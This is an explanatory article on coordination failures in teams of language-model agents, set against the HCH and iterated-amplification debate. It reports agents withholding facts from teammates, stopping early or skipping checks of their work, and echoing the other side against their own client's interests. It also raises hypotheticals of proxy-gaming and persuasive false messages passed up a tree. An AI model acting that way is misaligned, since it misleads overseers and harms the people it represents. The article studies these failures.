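# Coordination failures in teams of language-model agents, and what they show about breaking work into pieces

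## Why agent teams bear on the question of decomposition

An agent team is a group of programs, each run by a large language model, that work on one task and exchange messages about it. Developers have built such teams since 2023 for work such as programming, often with the same model behind every member. They reason that a task too big for one worker may be manageable for several who each take a piece. Some AI safety proposals extend this reasoning much further and would answer very hard questions with a tree of millions or billions of cooperating copies of a model. Nobody can build such a tree today, but a team of four is easy to build, and the failures of small teams are some of the only direct evidence about how copies of one model work together.

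Suppose a user asks a simulated software company for a program that tracks household spending. The company is one language model run four times, each time with a role prompt, an instruction that tells the model which position it holds: chief executive, designer, programmer or reviewer. The chief executive here is the orchestrator, which divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It asks the designer for a list of screens and the programmer for the code. The programmer writes the code and sends it to the reviewer, who runs it and reports that refunds make the monthly total wrong. The programmer fixes the sum, the reviewer reports no other problems, and the chief executive gives the program to the user.

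Each of the four is an agent, meaning a language model with a prompt, a running record of its conversation and the means to act, such as tools or messages. Two or more agents working on one task make a team, whether or not they run on the same model. If the programmer and the reviewer run on the same model, they differ only in their context, which is the text available to an agent when it produces its next output. Both can draw on whatever the model learned in training, but what one has read or decided reaches the other only through messages.

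### HCH and iterated amplification

The purest version of the large tree goes by the name HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano, who proposed it in 2016, asks the reader to picture a person, H, with a question-answering machine that replies to any question exactly as H would reply with the same machine at hand. In use it works like this:

1. H reads a question and, if it is easy enough, answers it.
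2. If it is too hard, H writes down smaller questions and puts each one to the machine.
3. Each smaller question reaches a fresh copy of H, who also has the machine and begins at step 1.
4. H reads the answers that come back and uses them to answer the original question.

A mathematician in this position might fail to prove a conjecture but see that three lemmas would be enough. Three copies of the mathematician each take a lemma. One finds a proof at once, while the other two ask for lemmas of their own. The process ends only if the questions keep getting smaller, since copies that pass every question on unchanged would delegate forever without doing any work. If each person asks ten subquestions, a tree with ten levels holds about 1.1 billion copies.

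HCH is an ideal, and iterated amplification is a way to train a model towards something like it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) write Amplify(H, X) for a system of a human expert H and several copies of the current model X. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each reply before asking the next, and then writes an answer. A helper model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines replies, so H is not needed at every step. X then learns to produce the final answer directly from the original question. This step is called distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the output of a larger or slower system. The improved X goes back into the team, and the cycle repeats.

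At the start X answers at random and H gets no useful help, so X can only learn to answer questions that H can answer alone. Once X can answer those, H can split slightly harder questions into pieces that X gets right, and X then learns to answer the harder ones too. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues write, the result approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, although the trained model need not contain any trace of the hierarchy. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the weak point, which is that the stronger model trains on a combined answer that only approximates the correct one.

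For some tasks, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, no person can judge an answer well, and the true results arrive years later. Developers then tend to reward a proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a capable system may learn to keep up appearances instead of doing the job. According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, training that closely imitates human judgement reduces this risk but keeps the system near human ability. Amplification, which splits a task among copies of the system, is supposed to raise that limit without giving up imitation. Each copy does only what a sensible person would do with a modest question, and the extra ability comes from combining their work.

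The safety case therefore depends heavily on decomposition. If a hard question has no parts that copies can answer separately, Amplify(H, X) does no better than X, X has nothing better to imitate, and progress stops. Designers could make up the lost ability by rewarding outcomes, but that would bring back the problem they adopted the scheme to avoid. The copies must also be able to work separately. If each must first absorb everything the others know, answering its part becomes as hard as answering the original question.

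*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* names three conditions as necessary, though probably not sufficient. Distillation must preserve the model's good aims, amplification must preserve them too, and some human experts must have enough general ability that, with enough time, memory and equally able assistants, they could eventually solve anything that any intelligence could solve. The last condition is a very strong claim. The summary offers no proof of it and mentions only that Ought, a non-profit that later ran trials of decomposition with people, was gathering evidence.

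Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five toy problems. In one, the model had to report where a given item ended up after the same shuffle of 64 items was applied up to 63 times. The question of where an item is after sixteen shuffles can be split into two: where it is after eight, and where eight more would take it from there. With this method, the model learned all five tasks almost as fast as it did with ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions.

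That is a real result about training, but it doesn't help answer the question of decomposition. A hand-written rule split the problems, and the paper concedes that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks. The shuffle problem also suits the method about as well as any problem could, because the answer to each subquestion is a single item, and the copy that asked would have no use for anything else about how another copy found it.

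### The dispute over bureaucracies

For realistic tasks, Christiano and colleagues rely on an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals. They give three reasons to think that collaboration is easier for copies of a model than for people. First, the collaboration can be inefficient, because a team that does only 10 per cent better than one copy still provides something to learn from. Second, the copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be suited to parallel work. Third, every copy is trained only to solve the problem in front of it, so nobody has to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences".

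In a 2022 piece, John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), argued against the last of these reasons. He calls HCH the infinite bureaucracy and expects it to fail as bureaucracies do. He argues that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, yet their organisations perform badly. Government intelligence services, much like an HCH tree, exist to inform the person at the top, and in his experience they are no less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies. Wentworth presented the piece as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, harsher than his considered view, but he had been making the underlying argument for some time.

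That argument concerns interfaces, a word Wentworth uses in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* for any tool or method that translates between two mismatched structures. His opening example is a refrigerator with one control marked for the freezer and another for the fresh food. The refrigerator has one thermostat and a valve that divides the cold air, so each control changes the temperature in both compartments, although the owner naturally assumes the two temperatures are independent.

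People misread one another in the same way. Wentworth once listened to a designer ask an engineer to put one element at the top of a web page and leave the rest where it was. The engineer kept replying that this would push everything else down. They went on for about half an hour, increasingly irritated, because the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down. Both wanted the same page, and neither stood to gain from the misunderstanding.

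A subquestion is an interface in this sense. Its wording has to give the copy below everything it needs, and the answer has to bring back everything the copy above needs. Wentworth claims that people find it hard to discover new ways to divide a problem at such interfaces. He sees the work of lawyers, accountants and programmers largely as translation, and takes the large sums clients pay them as a sign that good interfaces are scarce. Judging the answers is also hard, because someone who knows too little about a field to tell an expert from an impressive fraud will also struggle to pick an adviser who can, and more advisers do not help.

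Wei Dai, a computer engineer who is sceptical of HCH, thought this argument was too quick to generalise from human institutions to copies. Real people have different interests, even when most of them consciously mean well. They are also expensive, so institutions economise on coordinators, while an HCH tree could add as many as it liked. Dai's main support is the economics of the firm. On his reading, participants want different things in all the models economists use to explain how organisations are structured and why they are inefficient. If everyone had the same goal, all or most of the inefficiency in the models would disappear, and it would be a puzzle why large hierarchical firms exist at all.

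Wentworth had read some of the same literature and drawn the opposite lesson. He replied that the hard part is working out who or what contributed to a result, which is a hard information problem even when nobody is trying to claim undue credit. Producers learn from prices what is worth making, and they would still do so in a firm whose members shared every goal.

Another participant gave an example from the pandemic. The members of a shared house had spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk, even though they trusted each other to be honest. When they replaced the rules with a charge for each unit of risk, most of the negotiation stopped. Dai accepted the point about prices but gave it less weight. He answered that slow, detailed work is less of a problem when labour is free, and that conflicting interests add a different kind of distortion because they give each party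 a reason to misstate the price. He asked why shared aims and unlimited free labour would still not be enough.

Wentworth's most specific answer is a thought experiment about selection. A copy deep in the tree ignores its question and sends up a message that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. If the message is persuasive, the copy above passes it on, whether or not it is true. A vast tree produces many such messages, and the most persuasive ones reach the top, even if every copy along the way means well. The mechanism is coherent, but nobody in the exchange could say how often it would happen.

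Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave the reply that Wentworth found hardest to dismiss. Shah argued that in a human organisation, teaching everyone an elaborate procedure takes more effort the more people there are. When the members are copies, designers work out the protocol once and every member has it, so the same effort can produce a far more sophisticated one. Wentworth accepted this, but added that if so much depends on the protocol, it belongs at the centre of the proposals and people ought to be testing it.

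Shah also pointed to scale, since a hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a bureaucracy of 2<sup>100</sup> agents, which could try strategies that no human organization could. This argument is much less persuasive because, as Wentworth observed, bureaucracies do not seem to improve as they grow. Anyone who hopes that the trend reverses at some enormous size needs a separate argument for it.

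The dispute stalled because no available case could distinguish between the two explanations. Wentworth offered the example of start-ups of about twenty people, where colleagues seemed to him basically to share a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. But those colleagues, like the members of any human group, also had interests of their own, such as careers and reputations, so a defender of Dai's position can always blame some divergence of interest.

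### What a failure among copies can show

A team of agents running on one model comes closer to that version than any start-up does. The members have the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), they don't draw salaries or compete for promotion, and the experimenter can give them all the same goal in the same words. Some problems of organisations, such as a group never using a decisive fact that one member holds, may still occur among these copies when they share one goal. If one does, conflicting interests are not necessary for it, and a designer who removes the conflict cannot count on removing the problem.

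The inference is valid, but it does not show that interests matter little in human organisations. Conflicting interests could still be a common cause of failure there, and a department that hides a fact from its rivals may cause a far larger loss than a team of agents that forgets to mention one. A single example also does not refute Dai, who said that all *or most* of the inefficiency in the economists' models would disappear. Most of it could disappear even if some problems remained among copies, so the size of the loss matters as well as whether it occurs.

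A failure among copies does not establish Wentworth's explanation either. The agents may have lost the fact because good interfaces are scarce, as Wentworth argues, or because the model is poor at asking questions. Failures caused by a weakness in the model should decrease as models improve, and those caused by a badly chosen protocol should decrease with a better one, as Shah's reply suggests. If a failure persists despite both changes, Wentworth's explanation becomes considerably more plausible.

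Amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, can work with a clumsy team as long as the team outperforms a single copy by some margin. A list of failures in agent teams therefore doesn't by itself refute amplification. The more informative comparison is between the team and a single-agent baseline, in which one agent receives the whole task.

### How agent teams differ from an HCH tree

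In most agent teams, members can exchange many messages. The programmer and the reviewer in the software company can send each other twenty, and may argue, flatter each other or drift off the subject. In a basic HCH tree, a copy passes a question down and gets one answer back, so failures that need a long conversation to develop may have no counterpart there. But a copy that misreads its question can't ask what the questioner meant, whereas Wentworth's designer and engineer at least discovered that they had misunderstood each other. Later variants of HCH allow repeated exchanges, which let copies clarify questions but also let them drift off the subject.

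Role prompts are a more awkward problem because they can reintroduce the conflict that using copies was meant to remove. If one agent is told to finish a program quickly and another is told to find every fault in it, their goals conflict even if both run on the same model. A disagreement between them is therefore weak evidence against Dai. Clearer evidence comes from teams whose members differ only in what they know or which part of the work they have.

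Even agents with identical instructions may act as if their interests conflict, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of offices, rivalries and excuses. An agent that has nothing to gain from shifting blame may do it anyway, because it is imitating scenes in which people with something to gain usually shift blame. How far this separates agent teams from HCH is debatable. The members of an HCH tree are by definition imitations of a person, and Wentworth expects them to have human reflexes such as the reluctance to report evidence against one's own answer. Shah imagines a base model trained so that it simply tries to do the task, though he regards producing such a model as the hard part.

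Agent teams also differ from HCH trees in depth. The software company has two levels, while an HCH tree could have ten or a hundred. A small misunderstanding at each level might do little harm in a shallow team but ruin a deep tree. Or a deep tree might succeed where a shallow team fails, because it could devote nearly all of its copies to checking one another. Joe Collman made roughly this argument for HCH in a separate exchange with Wentworth. Experiments on teams of four or five agents cannot settle which effect would be larger.

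The last difference is how capable the members are. HCH assumes a careful person at every node, and the argument in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* applies only to someone above its threshold of generality. A model below that threshold could fail in a team for reasons that would never affect H. Iterated amplification also replaces its members with better ones after every round, so a team that fails with one model might not fail with its successor. A failure that one model showed in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about the proposal, but the evidence becomes considerably stronger if the failure persists across several generations of models.

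## How researchers classify and count the failures

Researchers need a definition that different people apply in the same way before they can say that a failure persists from one model to the next. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides 14 such definitions, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Each describes a type of error, or failure mode, that an annotator can mark in a trace, the full record of messages and actions in one run.

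### Building the taxonomy

The first traces came from five systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT simulate software companies like the one that wrote the spending program. In HyperAgent, a planner directs agents that search, edit and run existing code to fix bugs. Cemri and colleagues built a team of agents for AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Its supervisor directs agents that each operate one app. The AG2 agents solve maths problems together.

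Six experts read about 150 traces without a list of failures to look for. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label whatever they notice, compare the labels and keep reading until new material yields no new categories. The method suits a field without settled terms. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. Even if the six divided the traces between them, 20 hours each would allow about 48 minutes per trace, or five lines a second. They almost certainly did not read every line, and reading that fast makes conspicuous failures more likely to be noticed than subtle ones.

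Three annotators then tested the definitions in three rounds. In each round, they separately marked the same five new traces, then discussed their disagreements and added, merged or reworded failure modes. They spent about ten hours in total settling disagreements. In the final rounds, their agreement averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. That is high, but the annotators had negotiated the definitions with each other, so it is weaker evidence of how well a newcomer would do with only the written text. In a further round, on two systems that had not been used to develop the definitions, agreement was 0.79.

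Marking traces by hand was too slow for a large dataset, so Cemri and colleagues automated it. They gave OpenAI's model o1 a trace, the 14 definitions and some examples that experts had marked, and asked it which failures were present. On traces held back for the test, o1 agreed with the experts on 94 per cent of the yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which works out here at about 74 per cent. Chance agreement is high because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so annotators who usually answer "no" will often agree even if they have understood little.

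The automated annotator found 77 per cent of the failures that the experts had marked, and 83 per cent of its marks matched theirs. The test was small, since there were only 21 traces that three experts had each marked. Cemri and colleagues then applied the annotator to 1,642 traces from seven systems, which were the original five plus OpenManus and Magentic-One, two teams for general tasks such as web research.

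### What the percentages count

Cemri and colleagues sort the failure modes into three categories and give a percentage for each mode.

| Category | Failure mode | Definition | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The team breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8 |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent breaks the limits of its assigned role | 1.5 |
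| System design | Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes a finished step | 15.7 |
| System design | Loss of conversation history | An agent disregards recent exchanges and goes back to an earlier state | 2.8 |
| System design | Unawareness of termination conditions | The agents do not recognise when they should stop | 12.4 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again for no good reason | 2.2 |
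| Inter-agent misalignment | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information instead of asking | 6.8 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | The team drifts away from its objective | 7.4 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something that could affect another's decisions | 0.85 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it | 1.9 |
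| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's actions do not follow from its reasoning | 13.2 |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The team stops before it has met its goal or exchanged what it needed to | 6.2 |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | The team leaves out some or all checks of its result | 8.2 |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | The team checks its work inadequately | 9.1 |

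In a caption, Cemri and colleagues describe these figures as the prevalence of each failure mode in the 1,642 traces, but the 15.7 per cent for step repetition cannot be the share of runs that contained it. One run can contain several failures, yet the 14 figures add up to 100.05, as shares of a single total do after rounding.

The counts of individual runs also show that the percentages in the table are shares of all the failures that the annotator marked. Cemri and colleagues report these counts for 400 of the 1,642 runs, in which ChatDev and MetaGPT used two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. Step repetition occurs in 327 of them, which would be 20 per cent of all runs even if none of the other 1,242 contained any.

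On this reading, step repetition and reasoning-action mismatch together make up well over a quarter of the marks, while withheld information and ignored input together make up less than 3 per cent. These numbers provide little evidence that teams fail mainly because their members withhold information or ignore each other.

But the shares depend heavily on which runs went into the total. ChatDev runs on CodeLlama, a small and weak model, have eight marks each on average, while MetaGPT runs on Qwen2.5-Coder have about two, so one of these ChatDev runs affects the shares as much as four of the MetaGPT runs. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 also supply 83 per cent of all the traces. In the AG2 runs, the agents discuss a maths problem that all of them can read, and none starts with a private fact that another needs. AppWorld is the system in which agents hold separate information by design, because each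 has the documentation for its own app and only the supervisor has the user's login details, but it supplies only 30 of the 1,642 traces. The figure of 0.85 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how often agents withhold information when they have some to withhold.

The category names need similar caution. Cemri and colleagues classify unawareness of termination conditions as a system design failure, but in MetaGPT it occurs in 3 of 100 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder and 76 of 100 with CodeLlama, although the design is the same. They acknowledge that some failures in this category may come from the model's limitations. The "system design" label describes what happened in a run, and testing whether a better design would have prevented the failure would take a separate experiment.

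### Why annotators miss withheld information

One of the paper's cases shows how hard withholding is to see. The supervisor has to log in to the phone app. The phone agent has information about the required username format but does not mention it, and the supervisor does not ask. The supervisor tries repeatedly to log in and fails each time, so the task fails.

An annotator can easily see the repeated logins. To mark information withholding as well, the annotator has to know what the phone agent had read, realise that the supervisor needed it and notice that no message contains it. An annotator who misses this can reasonably describe the run as step repetition, or as the supervisor's failure to ask for clarification. Cemri and colleagues warn that when information is missing, an agent may have withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its context, and that an automated annotator may confuse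 failure modes with similar symptoms.

Their worked examples suggest that people do so too. In three of them, all from HyperAgent, the agent that searches the code works out a fix and does not send it to the planner:

- For a bug in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, it thinks of a workaround but sends only extracts from the code. The labels are information withholding and disobeying the role specification.
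- For a bug in pylint, a program that checks Python code, it finds the cause and writes a correction, then tells the planner only where the relevant code is. The label is reasoning-action mismatch.
- For another matplotlib bug, the note on the trace states that the agent proposed a solution "without communicating it to the Planner". The labels are step repetition, conversation reset and disobeying the role specification.

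Only one of the three is labelled as withheld information. Some of the 13.2 per cent labelled as reasoning-action mismatch may therefore also involve withheld information, though nobody has measured how much. These cases were also unusually easy to spot, because HyperAgent's log prints each agent's private reasoning next to its messages. An experimenter who gives a fact to only one agent avoids the difficulty of identifying withheld information, because she knows in advance what that agent should pass on.

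### Failures in successful runs

A run can receive marks and still succeed. Cemri and colleagues hid the outcomes of a set of ChatDev and MetaGPT runs from the annotator, then compared its marks with the results. Their percentages are consistent with 22 successful runs and 38 failed ones. The failed runs had about 1.3 marks each and the successful runs about 1, so the number of marks is only a weak guide to the outcome. In MetaGPT, disobeying the task specification was more common in successful runs (4 of 12) than in failed ones (3 of 18), though this isn't evidence that disobedience helps.

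Cemri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that some failures are more "fatal" than others, citing information withholding and unawareness of termination conditions, which appear only in failed runs. The phone agent's silence does look fatal, but the statistical evidence for the general claim is very weak. Withholding appears in one failed run of each system. If it had no effect on the outcome, both cases would still be among the 38 failed runs by chance about 40 per cent of the time. Unawareness of termination conditions appears in four runs, and all four would be failures by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

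The counts also come from outdated models. The most recent in the dataset is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and most of the traces come from older ones, including GPT-4o and CodeLlama. Developers have since replaced all of these several times. The definitions can still apply to newer models, because an agent can withhold a fact whatever model it runs on. But the percentages describe one collection of teams at one time, and there is no reason to expect a current team to repeat its steps as often as one running CodeLlama did.

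### Finding the agent and step responsible

MAST records which kinds of failure a trace contains, but a developer who wants to repair a team also needs to know which agent went wrong and when. Both are often hard to see. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how one invented fact or misdirected message can set off later errors that hide the original one.

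Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined responsibility in a way that much of the later work has adopted. An agent's mistake at a given step of a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with that action corrected, everything before it unchanged and everything after it adjusted to fit. If several mistakes in a run meet this definition, the earliest counts as the cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same rule and treats the choice of the earliest as a convention for annotation.

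The choice of convention can change which agent is held responsible for a failure. Suppose the programmer in the simulated software company adds up refunds wrongly and the reviewer, whose job is to catch such errors, approves the program. Correcting either action would save the run, so under Zhang and colleagues' rule the programmer is responsible, having acted first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point at which failure became inevitable. The run was recoverable until the reviewer approved the program, so under their rule the reviewer is responsible. Both rules are sensible, but datasets that use different rules will give different counts of which agents cause failures.

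Zhang and colleagues applied their definition to 184 failed runs from 127 teams, a dataset they call Who&When. An algorithm that assembles agents for a particular question built 126 of the teams, and the other was Magentic-One. Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them before discussing the difficult cases. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) cites the cost and ambiguity of such labels as reasons to look for methods that don't need them.

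Researchers can also ask a language model to find the error. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each log in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the error. Reading everything at once was best for identifying the agent responsible, with 53.5 per cent correct on average, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. Going step by step was best for identifying the step, but it averaged only 14.2 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o was therefore somewhat useful for finding the agent and almost useless for finding the step. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy on the step fell to nearly zero.

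The errors partly cancelled out over many runs. Despite their poor results on individual logs, all three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. MAST's totals for the common failure modes may likewise be roughly right even where individual annotations are wrong. But if annotators consistently overlook information withholding, its total will be too low, because errors in the same direction do not cancel.

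Part of the problem was that the logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but leave out the instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21 per cent of its cases, developers could not reliably assign responsibility from such a record. They collected 220 new failed runs with all the inputs included, some from a system with a single agent. The best method that only read the traces named the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 54 and 17 per cent. The loss was proportionally much larger for the step, as one would expect if many errors can be recognised only by someone who knows what the agent had been given. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, to see whether a change there would help, raised the accuracy on the step to only 33 per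 cent.

Even with full records, the step identified is usually wrong. Some of this error may come from the expert labels used as the answer key, since Chen and colleagues' experts often disagreed at first. Their initial agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale similar to kappa.

The much higher figures come from artificial failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to compare the wording of the steps within a run and pick the one most likely to have caused the failure. It found the exact step in 91 per cent of 6,257 runs into which researchers had inserted an error, but in only 27 per cent of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected. An inserted error may leave traces in the wording that a natural one does not, and the program also had far fewer natural failures to learn from. The results do not distinguish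 between these explanations, but the lower figure is the relevant one for a developer whose team of agents is failing.

All of this work looks for a single cause, but a MAST trace often contains several failures. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) tried to use the connections between them. They first looked for pairs of error types in which one tends to come before the other and makes it more likely. To test some of these pairs, they had a language model repair the earlier error and continue the run with all tool results unchanged, then checked whether the later error disappeared. One pair that passed was reasoning-action mismatch followed by premature termination. A model then reads each new trace twice, the second time looking for errors that usually follow those it has already found.

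This helped most of the models tested find more errors, though they had found few to begin with. On TRAIL, a benchmark that labels the type and location of each error, the best model in the main comparison got both right about 15 per cent of the time for general tasks and 2 per cent for software tasks.

For MAST, Hou and colleagues asked eight models to identify only the types of failure in 393 AG2 traces. The best model scored about 42 per cent on F1, which combines the share of failures found with the share of reported failures that are correct. A program that always answered "no" would be right 69.5 per cent of the time, more often than any of the eight models. On average across the failure modes, only 29 per cent of the failures the best model reported were correct. Reporting failures at random would have been correct about as often, since "yes" was the right answer in 30.5 per cent of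 cases.

These results are hard to reconcile with the kappa of 0.77 that Cemri and colleagues report for their own annotator. Experts had marked at most 30 of the AG2 traces, so nearly all the reference answers in this test came from o1. Either the eight models are poor at recognising the failures, or o1's marks on these traces are much less reliable than they appeared in its small validation test. Having experts annotate a few dozen more AG2 traces would help decide between these explanations.

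## Agents that lose their assigned role

A competent agent can still spoil a team's work by losing its assigned role, which happens in three ways. In role flipping, an agent starts to act as its partner. For example, the programmer in the simulated software company might start giving the chief executive instructions. In echoing, an agent drops its own aim and mirrors its partner's language and point of view, so that a buyer and a seller both end up talking like the seller. In persona drift, an agent's character or manner fades over a long session, with or without a partner to copy. Disobeyed roles account for only 1.5 per cent of the marks in MAST, but most of the traces in MAST come from teams that write software or solve maths problems together. In negotiations, some models lose their role in most conversations.

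### Role flipping in CAMEL

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) presented one of the first frameworks for agent teams. Two agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo work on a task together. One gives instructions step by step, and the other carries them out. For example, an agent playing a stock trader tells an agent playing a Python programmer how to build a trading program. In some early conversations the agents flipped roles, with the assisting agent suddenly giving instructions and the instructing agent following them.

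Li and colleagues added rules to the prompts to stop agents from switching roles. The assisting agent's prompt includes the lines "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" and requires every answer to begin with "Solution" and end with "Next request". The software also stopped any conversation in which the assisting agent gave an instruction. In a dataset of 25,000 conversations between pairs such as an accountant and an actor, such instructions were the most common reason for a conversation to end, so the rules did not solve the problem.

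These endings became considerably rarer when Li and colleagues removed the fixed format for answers, and also when they gave both agents a list of subtasks in advance. Having to end every answer with a request may have made the assisting agent more likely to give orders. With either change, though, the assisting agent more often promised to do something and then did nothing.

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, searched the same dataset for role flips by looking for misplaced labels, such as "Solution" in a message from the instructing agent. They found flips in 2.94 per cent of conversations. Flips rarely occurred in the first six messages, and conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole dataset.

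The lack of flips early in conversations is better evidence that roles weaken over time than the greater length of conversations with flips. A long conversation has more chances to contain a flip, so conversations with flips would be longer on average even if the risk were the same at every message. The 2.94 per cent figure is probably too low. Das and colleagues found flips only by the instructing agent, presumably because CAMEL stopped the conversation whenever the assisting agent flipped.

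In one example, an accountant tells an actor to enter some expenses into the accounting software, and the actor promises to do it. The accountant then apologises for a supposed error and asks the actor to repeat the last instruction. The actor quotes it, and the accountant responds as if it were an order, promising to enter all the expenses itself. The actor then asks for the next request, although neither agent has entered any expenses.

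Das and colleagues call a message with neither label, such as the accountant's apology, an interruption. Flips occurred in 8.2 per cent of conversations with an interruption and in about 1.1 per cent of those without one (calculated from their figures). When a conversation contained both, the interruption came first 89 per cent of the time. Confusion may well trigger flips, but longer conversations have more chances for both interruptions and flips, which exaggerates the connection.

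### Echoing in negotiations

Flipping roles in CAMEL wastes effort, but the two agents still share a goal. Losing a role matters more when an agent represents someone whose interests differ from its partner's. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and two colleagues at Salesforce (2025) combined 22 customer agents with three seller agents, giving 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations. The customers booked hotel rooms, bought cars or ordered industrial supplies. In a fourth setting, a patient consulted a doctor. Each agent had private instructions, tools and a scoring rule. A hotel customer, for instance, gained a point for every dollar it stayed under budget.

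In one car negotiation, the buyer ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the seller on GPT-4o. The seller offered a Toyota RAV4 for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The buyer replied as if it were the dealer, praising the car and offering concessions. It said it could include the camera and keep the total for "this fantastic 2024 Toyota RAV4" at $35,000. The seller didn't object, called it a great deal and started on the paperwork.

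Although the buyer had lost its role, the agreed price was still $1,000 below what the seller had asked. A buyer running on OpenAI's o3 made a much more serious mistake. When the seller said that it had no details of a certain battery cell in its catalogue, the buyer wrote a formal proposal to supply 100,000 of the cells itself for $320,000, even though its client had sent it to buy them.

Shekkizhar and colleagues counted such cases by having GPT-4o read each completed conversation and decide whether an agent had abandoned its role. In the three business settings, the rates ranged from about 5 to 70 per cent, depending on the model and the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations in all three, while GPT-5 stayed between 2 and 10 per cent. GPT-4o echoed in 58 per cent of car negotiations but only 17 per cent of those over industrial supplies. Larger models did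 not reliably echo less, since Llama 3.1 8B and 70B echoed in only 11.5 and 9.1 per cent of conversations. Echoing was much less common overall in medical consultations.

Reasoning, the step-by-step working that some models write before they answer, reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7 per cent of conversations to 32.8 per cent. The rate varied by no more than 0.2 percentage points between low, medium and high reasoning effort. In the reasoning that Shekkizhar and colleagues examined, the agents rarely checked whether a reply suited their role.

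Human reviewers checked 150 of the conversations and confirmed about 87 per cent of the cases that GPT-4o had marked as echoing. Other models used a stricter standard for staying in role. On a separate sample, GPT-4o marked 28 per cent of conversations as echoing and GPT-4.1 marked 46 per cent. The large differences between the tested models are therefore more trustworthy than any exact rate.

It is also unclear how much harm echoing does, because Shekkizhar and colleagues do not compare the deals that echoing customers got with those of customers who stayed in role. The judge looked mainly for language that belongs to the other side. In one hotel conversation, the customer had already secured a room for $140 when it began talking like a receptionist and said it looked forward to welcoming the guest, so the lapse did not harm its client. About 93 per cent of all runs ended in a completed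 transaction, so a developer who checks only for completion will miss echoing.

Stronger role prompts did not eliminate the problem. One version told the customer that it was not responsible for the hotel's business success, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed about as often as before. A structured response worked much better, reducing echoing to 9 per cent. Each reply needed two fields, first a short description of the agent's role and then the message, and only the message went to the partner.

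The drop from an overall average of about a third exaggerates the format's benefit. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested the format in 24 configurations, using only GPT and Claude Sonnet models because the Gemini models could not combine it with tools. This excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst performer, and two of the included models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, had rarely echoed even without the format. The format probably did help models such as GPT-4o considerably.

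Reminding agents of their roles every few turns did not keep them in role. The software added the reminder to the agent's own earlier messages, and the model seems to have treated it as part of the pattern to continue. One agent playing a customer confirmed the reservation and offered further help, as if it were the hotel, then ended its message with the reminder that it was a customer. The structured format puts the role before the message, so it can still affect what the agent writes.

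### Persona drift in long sessions

An agent's manner can change even when it has no opponent to imitate. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models by having pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret. Larger models drifted more, and assigning a persona did not reliably prevent drift in the two models that drifted most.

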